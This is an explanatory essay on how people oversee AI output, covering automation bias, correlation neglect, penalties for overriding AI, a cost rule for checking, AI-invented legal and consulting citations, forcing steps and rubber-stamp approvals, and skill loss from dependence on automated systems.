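The experiments and a small online replication together covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants' odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was accurate than when it was faulty.

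### Cognitive surrender, offloading and automation bias

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task but keeps thinking about the problem. An insurance assessor is offloading if she has the system add up twelve invoices and then decides herself whether the policy covers the damage, but surrendering if she signs the system's decision without considering the claim.

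The distinction between offloading a task and surrendering judgement is less clear when the task itself requires judgement. Suppose she asks the system to list the relevant exclusions, then reasons carefully from its list. She has offloaded the reading, but she has also let the system decide which exclusions are relevant. If the list leaves out the one that matters, her careful reasoning can't help.

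Shaw and Nave present surrender as part of a theory that adds AI as a "System 3" to the familiar division of thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They argue that surrender is a tendency to stop deliberating, which makes it broader than automation bias, a term for particular errors. They also accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is the better judge.

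Surrender describes how a person reached a decision, and automation bias describes how the weight they gave the system compares with the evidence, so either can occur without the other. An assessor who sensibly pays £60 claims without reading them has surrendered, but she isn't biased. If she thinks for an hour about the video of the burst pipe and still signs the refusal, she shows automation bias without having surrendered.

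The idea of surrender is not entirely new, since Skitka and Mosier's definition of automation bias already covered shortcuts of this kind and complacency covers much of the rest. The experiments also don't show that people stopped thinking, because they recorded only what participants asked, what they answered and how sure they felt. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball question for a minute, read the chatbot's explanation and found it persuasive would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer at once. Shaw and Nave have clearly shown that people adopt wrong answers from chatbots, but to measure surrender separately, researchers would have to track what participants were thinking.

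### Having an answer raises confidence

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers increased.

People who feel sure are less likely to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

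In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined.

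| Experiment | Stakes | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: AI on request | None | 17% | 1% |
| | 10 cents | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth: reminder of the stakes before each question | None | 32% | 2% |
| | 10 cents | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth: AI advice shown automatically | None | 35% | 1% |
| | 10 cents | 39% | 7% |

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* found that, across its experiments, people got 27.5% of questions right alone and 9.2% with AI. People with AI were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, they then asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

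AI may make people feel surer without changing how sure they need to be before they will answer. This explanation is simpler than that of Marcoccia and colleagues, who suggest that AI changes the standard itself. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, average confidence with these stakes was about 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. People who felt that sure had good reason to answer, but they were overconfident.

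#### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

The researchers chose film details that people seldom write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Its answers therefore gave people no real reason to say "I don't know" less often. If the model had usually been right, people would have had good reason to do so, and the change would not have indicated a problem.

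But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked the questions this way. Someone whose chatbot had been right about most things that week could reasonably expect it to be right about the colour of a uniform. The results show that people failed to notice when the AI was likely to be wrong, which is different from knowingly trusting a bad source.

Because of this design, the drop in accuracy is also weak evidence about ordinary use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. If the model had usually been right, the same readiness to answer would have raised people's scores.

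The assessor might decline to answer by asking the family for a plumber's report before she decides. She will probably ask for the report if she sees a stain she can't interpret and has no proposed answer. If her screen already shows "slow leak, refuse", she may not realise that she can't interpret the stain herself.

### Agreement mistaken for independent support

Suppose the assessor starts out thinking that a burst pipe and a slow leak are equally likely. A photograph shows a brown stain that is four times as likely after a slow leak as after a burst, so she now thinks a slow leak is 80% likely. The system also gives 80%. If it used separate evidence of the same strength, the odds of a slow leak would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is about 94%. If it used the same stain, she should stay close to 80%, because its agreement shows little more than that she read the photograph correctly.

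Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues give the example of a physician who counts a test result twice because she doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes it into account. They prove that when people make this mistake, an informative recommendation can make their decisions worse. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would avoid this by giving the recommendation only as much weight as its new information deserved. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna compares the effect to an echo chamber.

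The same group developed the idea in November, when Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when the harm should occur. Their model has two main quantities. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Her trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI, where 1 means she takes its evidence at face value. If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can make her less accurate only when

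λ > 1 − β/2

With β = 1, she must already know more than half of the AI's evidence. If she trusts the AI half as much, she must already know more than three-quarters of it.

Suppose a person has ten equally useful pieces of evidence, which together make her right 76% of the time. A system's only evidence is five of those ten pieces. If she counts its opinion as new evidence, the model implies that her accuracy falls to about 75%. This is a small loss, but she would also feel much surer than she should.

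Kong and colleagues then tested the model on existing data from online workers who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, saw a response from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the workers gave the AI just over a quarter of the weight they should have. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% for a weak AI to do harm in this way. The data also rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely.

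The workers lost more accuracy by trusting GPT-4o too little than by trusting it too much. When they disagreed with it, they eventually accepted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the answer more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same kind of rule did slightly worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's arguments and spot weak ones.

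Radiology provides stronger evidence of correlation neglect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Some read the same cases both ways, at least two weeks apart. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

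Agarwal and colleagues compared several explanations. The one that fit best was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray. An expert can therefore underrate a system and still be misled when it agrees with them. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or started with mistaken beliefs about the AI.

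### Managers reward compliance

An assessor who correctly judges that the system is wrong may still sign its proposal to protect herself. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, some participants decided whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and others acted as managers and set their bonuses. According to the ResponseSource press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when doing so led to a better result. The press release doesn't give the size of the penalty.

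Managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly, according to *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*. This gives employees a reason to follow advice they don't believe. Suppose the assessor is 60% sure that a proposed refusal is wrong. If she overrides it and is right, she gets no extra money, but if she is wrong, she loses £100 of her bonus. Overriding would cost her £40 on average, so she signs the refusal. This isn't automation bias, because she hasn't given the system's advice too much weight in judging the case, but the family is still refused.

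Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. A manager who has seen this happen might sensibly ask assessors not to override the system. That wouldn't justify cutting the pay of an assessor who had good evidence for overriding it, but a manager who sees only the outcome may not be able to distinguish good evidence from luck without asking why the assessor disagreed.

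The way a firm describes its software may also affect how well people check its work. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports an experiment in which managers looked for errors in work attributed to an AI "tool" or an AI "employee". The label made little difference to most managers, but those whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 16% fewer errors when the work was attributed to an "employee". Emma Wiles, one of the researchers, suggests that people feel a tool's mistakes are their own, but attribute mistakes to the software when it has a human name.

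### Trust and checking can vary separately

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users, and found almost no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they double-checked them (r = 0.01, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking). About two-thirds said they double-checked before acting, and 37% said they generally trusted the answers.

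The survey used one question for trust and one for checking, and people may overstate how much they check. Because the sample was so small, the survey could also have missed a weak link between the two. But the result makes sense if some people check out of habit or because their work requires it, as when an accountant who trusts her calculator still adds up a column twice.

Shaw and Nave did find that people who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. These results are compatible, because people can check an answer and still follow it. Two assessors might both open the file, but the one with more trust in the system may be more easily satisfied by what she finds. An insurer therefore can't use a survey of trust to tell how many files its assessors read, or a count of opened files to tell how they weighed the contents.

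### The causes that persist in experts

Experts can test a fluent but wrong answer against what they know, but experience only partly protected radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. Experts may also be swayed by a process that looks methodical. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a hypothetical investment decision. Executives with AI-based advice rated the decision's quality higher, partly because they trusted the adviser more and partly because the process seemed more structured.

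Parasuraman and Manzey found that inattention persists among experts too. They may have even more reason to look away, since they usually have other work that needs their skill.

Correlation neglect affects experts, as the radiologists showed, and training could make it worse. If an assessor and a system have both learned from the same insurer's past decisions, they will tend to notice the same things and so agree more often, including when both are wrong.

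It is less clear how much an AI's answer inflates an expert's confidence, because Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles and Marcoccia's were trying to remember films. A surveyor who has cut open 3,000 pipes may be much better than they were at recognising a case she can't judge.

Expertise does not protect people from a manager who penalises overrides, and may even put them in a harder position. An expert who often spots the system's mistakes may have to choose between her judgement and her bonus every week, a choice that a novice who rarely spots them will seldom face.

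## How the effort of checking changes scrutiny

The number of files a claims assessor opens depends partly on friction, which is the time, effort or interruption between a system's output and the assessor's acceptance of it. A button that approves fifty claims at once removes nearly all of this friction.

When an assessor reads the plumber's note in a file, she is spending effort on checking. A screen that makes her wait ten seconds or confirm that she is sure interrupts her before she accepts a proposal, whether or not she checks anything. Producing the work also takes effort. This is friction only in a looser sense, because it comes before there is any output to accept, but it still slows acceptance, since a letter must be written before anyone can sign it. AI removes most of the effort of production but often leaves checking as slow as before. Whoever designs the software decides how many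 interruptions to keep.

### Work that takes no effort to produce

When a page takes seconds to write, people write more pages for others to read. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, warned that a lawyer using his own judgement will write three pages where commercial AI produces 60 pages of loosely connected text, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, which summarised an investigation by *The Guardian*. At two minutes a page, the reader's task grows from six minutes to two hours. The assessor has under ten minutes for a whole claim. If families and builders start sending her 60-page letters, she will read a smaller share of each one, even though her own system has not changed.

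Effort was also a sign of care. A six-page complaint that cited the right clauses of the policy used to mean the family had spent an evening on it, so the assessor might sensibly have read such complaints first. Now anyone can produce such a complaint in a minute.

The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found something similar in a 2025 study of job applications on Freelancer.com. Before language models, employers favoured workers who had tailored their applications to the job. Tailoring was a fair guide to who would do the work well, but it stopped being one after language models arrived. In the researchers' model of a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

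When readers can no longer tell from how work looks whether it was done carefully, they have to check the work itself, at a time when there is more of it to check.

### When a check pays

Suppose a system gets a share e of its results wrong. A check catches a share d of those errors, each uncaught error costs L, and checking one result costs c. On average, the check pays when

e × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. The statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised a version of this rule for factories in the 1980s. He advised manufacturers to inspect every incoming part if the defect rate was greater than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and otherwise to inspect none.

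Suppose an uncaught error costs an insurer $500, and checking a claim costs $10 of an assessor's time and catches 70% of errors. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.7 × $500 = $17.50, which is more than the check costs. If the error rate falls to 2%, the average loss prevented is only $7, so checking is no longer worth the $10.

| Error rate | Claims checked | Errors that get through | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total cost |
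|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 15 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $17,500 |
| 5% | None | 50 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2% | All | 6 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| 2% | None | 20 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

An insurer that follows the rule will check everything while it uses the worse system and stop checking when it upgrades to the better one. The insurer's decision is sensible, because its total cost falls from $17,500 to $10,000, but the number of families who get a wrong letter each month rises from 15 to 20.

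With these figures, checking is no longer worthwhile when the error rate drops below about 2.9%. At 2.8%, the insurer would therefore send letters unchecked, and 28 would be wrong, nearly twice as many as with the checked 5% system. An unchecked system releases fewer errors than the checked 5% system only if its error rate is below 1.5%.

The rule treats all claims alike, but errors on some cost more than errors on others. Suppose an error costs $1,500 on each of 200 large claims and $250 on each of the other 800. The average is still $500. Even at a 2% error rate, checking a large claim prevents an average loss of $21, so the insurer should check those 200 and leave the rest. It also has to keep its record of the system's errors up to date. Checking 50 random claims each month would cost $500, which is a waste under the rule, but the insurer needs those checks to estimate the error rate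 that the rule uses.

#### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose the assessor bears only a tenth of the $500 loss when a letter is wrong, perhaps through a small mark against her at the end of the year. She still bears the whole cost of checking, because she has to finish 1,000 claims whether or not she checks them. Her L is then $50. With the 5% system, a check saves her an average of $1.75 and costs her $10, so she stops checking. She would start again only if the system were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

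All 50 errors then get through, and the total cost rises from $17,500 to $25,000. This can happen without bias. The assessor can know the error rate exactly and still sign everything, though pride in her work or sympathy for the families may well keep her reading.

The insurer can be in the same position. If it wrongly refuses a family's claim and the family doesn't complain, the insurer keeps the money, so its own loss may be zero or negative. Whether the check is worthwhile then depends on whether L includes the family's loss on the kitchen.

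### Invented citations in court

Legal citations are a good test of the rule because some of their errors take very little effort to catch. A language model can invent a court case with names, a date and a reference number. In 2023, Manhattan judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had made up.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found AI-hallucinated material in filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In Britain, a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October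 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Anyone can look up an American case for free on CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The site takes one citation at a time, but a version for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

#### Flycatcher

In June 2025, a defence lawyer in the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and he then submitted a third document with yet another invented case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, which means that the client lost without a decision on the merits. She then ordered the lawyer in October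 to pay $38,877.59 towards the costs of the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the fakes.

If he had spent a minute looking up each of the 60 citations, the check would have taken an hour and cost $575 at the rate the court accepted for the opposing lawyer. It would have caught nearly every invented case, so it would have been worth the money if the chance of an award that large was at least 1.5%, even without counting the client's lost case.

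He said he ran the brief through three rounds of AI review. If the reviewing model had no access to court records, it could check only whether a citation looked plausible, and invented citations usually do. In the rule's terms, he would then have incurred c three times for a check whose d was close to zero.

Before June 2025, he might have underestimated how often AI invents cases or how much trouble an invented case would cause. That can't explain his later filings, because the judge had told him about both by then. She found that he either knew his cases were not real law or had consciously avoided finding out. The rule for when a check is worth making is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular person will make it.

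When a filer skips checks, opposing lawyers and judges have to do them. The lawyer who uncovered the invented cases in *Flycatcher* asked for $43,086.59, and Judge Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because the lawyer who had filed the cases worked alone and had limited means. She credited the investigation with saving the court substantial time. Greenberg Traurig suggests that awards like this may give lawyers a financial reason to look for invented cases in their opponents' filings, which would make filers bear more of the expense of the checks they skip.

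Judges have also missed invented material in their own orders. In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI to draft a federal court order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted legislation and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the injunction and gave the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

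#### Fewer fakes, subtler errors

Charlotin doesn't think invented citations are a major problem, and the number of new cases is falling. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin's database can't show what share of lawyers skip the check, because it leaves out the many who looked up their citations and the fakes that no court noticed.

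Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If so, checking is less valuable than it was, but it may still be worthwhile. If a model invented only one citation in 1,000, a one-minute lookup of each citation at $575 an hour would save money on average whenever an invented case cost the lawyer more than about $9,600.

Confirming that a cited case exists does not show whether a brief describes it accurately. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, the legal documents company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in American filings and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

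Somebody has to read the cited case to catch these errors. At 20 minutes a case, reading 60 cases takes 20 hours and costs $11,500, twenty times as much as looking them up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice some other mistakes. In tests that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped a strong argument from an earlier filing. As software takes over the one-minute checks, a growing share of the remaining errors will take an hour to find.

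### Invented sources in consultants' reports

Consultants have more staff than a lawyer working alone, and large firms have review procedures. Yet Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report that cited nonexistent research papers and contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to Newsday (2025). Besides suffering embarrassment, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), or about 22% of the fee.

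KPMG withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all objected to its claims about them (Constantin 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). A phone call to any of the four would have been an easy check. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text and invented sources, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources (City AM, *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). It also found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report were to sources that did not exist (Raconteur).

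In November 2026 GPTZero rejected 15 of the 89 sources in a year-old Accenture report on farming in Africa. Accenture blames human error, and GPTZero accepts that its analysis doesn't prove AI wrote the text. Some of the errors were easy to find. For example, the report gave Ghana's rank in an index of governments' readiness for AI as 47th, but the index ranks it 141st. *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, in the Swedish newspaper Dagens PS, lists known cases at Accenture and all of the "Big Four" accounting firms. Outsiders found the errors in every case, but the newspaper points out that errors a firm catches before publication never appear on such a list.

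Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* that indicates how common skipped checks are, which a list of scandals can't show. By early 2026, about one in 176 biomedical papers (56.9 per 10,000) contained invented references, twelve times the rate in 2023. Most researchers therefore either check their references or never had an invented one, but the check takes a minute, and a paper usually has several authors who could do it.

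Involving several people may even contribute to the problem. If a junior consultant expects the manager to check the sources, and the manager assumes the junior has already done so, each sees little benefit in another check. A long, tidy list of references makes it easier to skip the check, because until recently people had to find the sources before they could produce such a list.

### Experiments with added friction

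If people skip worthwhile checks, an employer can try to slow them down with a forcing step, a deliberate obstacle meant to make them think before accepting an output.

#### Making people supply the right answer

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, shows that it matters which part of checking takes extra effort. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and they had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

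Bengio and colleagues report that participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants, and accuracy did not differ between the groups in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. Having to find the right number may have stopped some people from rejecting figures on a vague suspicion.

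The rule should also account for false corrections. Suppose the assessor checks all 1,000 claims from the system with a 2% error rate, at a cost of $10,000. She catches 14 errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct proposals, which introduces about ten new errors. The net reduction is only about four errors.

In many claims systems, an assessor can approve a proposal with one click, but to override it she has to enter a new amount and write a reason. An insurer that wants her to catch more errors could also ask for a reason when she approves the refusal of a large claim.

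Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, unlike the combination of money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying their best.

Checking harder can't make up for not knowing what to look for. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for classifying emissions. They spent 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with right ones. If 5% of results are wrong and each error loses $500, a check that costs $10 prevents an average loss of $20.50 when it catches 82% of errors, but only $7.75 when it catches 31%.

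#### Making people think first

Zana Buçinca and colleagues published the best-known experiment on forcing steps in 2021. About 200 online workers chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion straight away, with an explanation. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click to ask for the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people with these forcing steps did better than people who had only explanations. But they disliked the steps, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The steps most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who were already the most inclined to think without them.

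Deciding first also removes much of the time saved. If the assessor spends half an hour on a claim before she sees the system's proposal, the system is useful only as a second opinion. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before they see an AI's, but warn that this could make them cling to an early mistake. They have not yet tested whether this improves accountants' judgement.

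The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate friction, but consumers usually abandon products that demand effort. A supplier that sells a claims system on its speed has a reason to leave out forcing steps, even if they would help its customers make fewer mistakes.

#### Showing people where to look

The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tried a gentler approach. Participants used AI to write two summaries of company profiles. Purple highlighting marked words in the AI's text that matched the request or known sources, orange marked statements that might be untrue, and blue marked things the AI had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw two, and a third saw plain text.

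Two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. People caught more mistakes and omissions without taking much longer, although the article doesn't give the size of either effect. Participants who benefited were no more likely to say that the highlighting had helped them, so an employer that relied on a satisfaction survey might remove it.

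Accenture and MIT call orange highlighting "beneficial friction", but it also makes checking easier by showing readers which sentences to doubt, so they don't have to check the whole page. That may be why the highlighting added little time.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which Qazi's team tested a similar idea. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians, the treatment group, saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a red, amber or green light rating its advice on each case. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the judgements of three AI models from different families.

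Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, and the data were compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The overall gain is about half the score gap between sound and flawed advice in the team's earlier trial, though that trial used a different model and other physicians.

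It isn't clear that the nudge made anyone think harder. The lights also gave physicians new evidence, the opinions of three other models. A physician who ignored ChatGPT whenever the light was red would probably have scored higher even without thinking harder. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need another group whose lights interrupted them but gave no information.

For an employer, the evidence a warning provides may matter more than the interruption it causes. Suppose the insurer with the 2% system adds a warning light that comes on for 100 of its 1,000 claims, including 14 of the 20 with errors. Checking a flagged claim prevents an average loss of 0.14 × 0.7 × $500 = $49, while checking any other claim prevents only about $2.30. If the assessor checks just the flagged claims, about ten errors get through instead of 20, and the total cost falls from $10,000 to about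 $6,100. This works only if the light often comes on when the system is wrong, which it won't if it runs on a model that makes the same mistakes.

### When approval becomes a ritual

The simplest forcing step is a box that people click to give approval. It is easy to add and leaves a record that a person agreed. But if people click without reading, d is close to zero, and by the rule even a one-second check isn't worth the time.

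The programming tool Claude Code normally asks before it changes files or runs commands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings they saw when prescribing drugs.

People who read every request carefully may still approve most of them. If 98% of the proposals the assessor reviews are right, she should approve about 98% of them, and a doctor may have good reason to override a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. Scrutiny should be judged by whether people approve bad requests less often than good ones, which can't be determined from the overall approval rate.

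Web browsers provide a better comparison. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser could not confirm that a website was genuine, users clicked through 70% of the warnings in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. For warnings about malicious software, the figures were 23% and 7%. People were evidently not clicking through every warning by reflex. Warnings about a site's identity often appeared on harmless sites with badly managed certificates, so users had more reason to ignore them. The two browsers also designed and stored their warnings differently.

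Approval is most likely to become a ritual when the same box appears for every case, the right answer is nearly always yes, and the box contains nothing to help someone decide. Huang and colleagues warn that compulsory verification can become "ceremonial". If the assessor has to tick "I have reviewed this file" 1,000 times a month, at five seconds each, she will spend almost an hour and a half a month on it, though only 20 of those ticks come when a review could change anything.

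Experienced programmers seem to respond to the effort of checking by no longer approving each action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for steps that looked wrong, though people who use a tool for that long may also differ from those who don't.

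An insurer could test whether its assessor catches errors by slipping in a few proposals that it knows to be wrong and stopping the letters before they reach any families. Airports test security staff in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. If the assessor catches seven out of ten wrong proposals, her checks are roughly as reliable as the insurer assumed. If she approves all ten, the tick box isn't making her check the proposals, and adding a second one probably won't either.

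### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced rules for 2027 that make producing work take more effort again. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

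Publishing the names means that a careless author risks bearing more of the loss from a bad paper, which previously only a few reviewers would have seen before rejecting it. The video partly restores effort as a sign of care, because an author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, whereas one who doesn't has to learn it first or read out a script. But AI can write that script, and an author can fluently explain a wrong proof, so the video checks the author more than the theorem. Reviewers still have to check the theorem themselves or use a proof checker such as Lean.

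The cap applies to each author and does not limit the number of authors. Each of the two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

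## Dependence on systems: lost skills and shared failures

When a check shows that a system's proposal is wrong, somebody has to find the right answer another way. People have to do this for thousands of cases if the whole system stops working. An insurer depends on its claims system if it cannot produce good enough answers fast enough without it.

Suppose an insurer's ten assessors use a system to handle 10,000 claims a month, and the system fails. To find out how dependent the insurer is on it, managers could start by asking whether anyone can still do the work without it. All ten assessors can, because they know how to price a kitchen.

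They should then ask how soon the assessors could start and how many claims they could handle. At the old pace of 30 to 60 minutes a claim, the ten assessors could decide 1,600 to 3,200 claims a month. After two weeks, between 3,400 and 4,200 families would be waiting. The insurer could survive a two-day failure, and in a longer one it could prioritize the largest claims, but it could not work this way for a year.

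Finally, the managers should ask whether the alternative would fail on the same cases. A second supplier might be able to take over all 10,000 claims within an hour if the first system broke down. But if the second supplier's system also misclassifies burst pipes as slow leaks, the insurer will still wrongly refuse those claims.

People depend on a system when they would struggle to replace it, however often they use it. The assessor may open her email program a hundred times a day, yet she could switch to another within a few hours. Her employer might run a flood model only once a year, to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and have nobody who could produce the figure without it.

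Some measures of dependence don't show whether people could replace the system. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a "dependency ratio", which divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and AI together. If a claims system is right 98% of the time with or without the assessor, the ratio is 1, regardless of how many people could take over the system's work.

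### Bainbridge's argument about rare failures

Bainbridge explained in 1983 how automation can remove the human alternative. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they know how to and leave people the rest. One of the remaining tasks is taking over when the automatic controls fail, so the company keeps an operator mainly for rare failures.

Operators need skill to take over from automatic controls. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. People lose this skill without practice, and the automatic controls now do the work that used to provide that practice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. After some years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may no longer have the skill or knowledge to take over well.

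The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires unusual actions and more skill than an ordinary day does. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop this feel, but an operator in an emergency may have to act at once.

An insurance assessor has more time. She can stop for an hour and look up the price of floorboards, so a slow start does little harm. But the argument about memory applies to her, as does Bainbridge's point that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones. If the system handles every simple kitchen claim, she will get an unusual one without having assessed the hundreds of ordinary kitchens from which she would have learned to see what is unusual about it.

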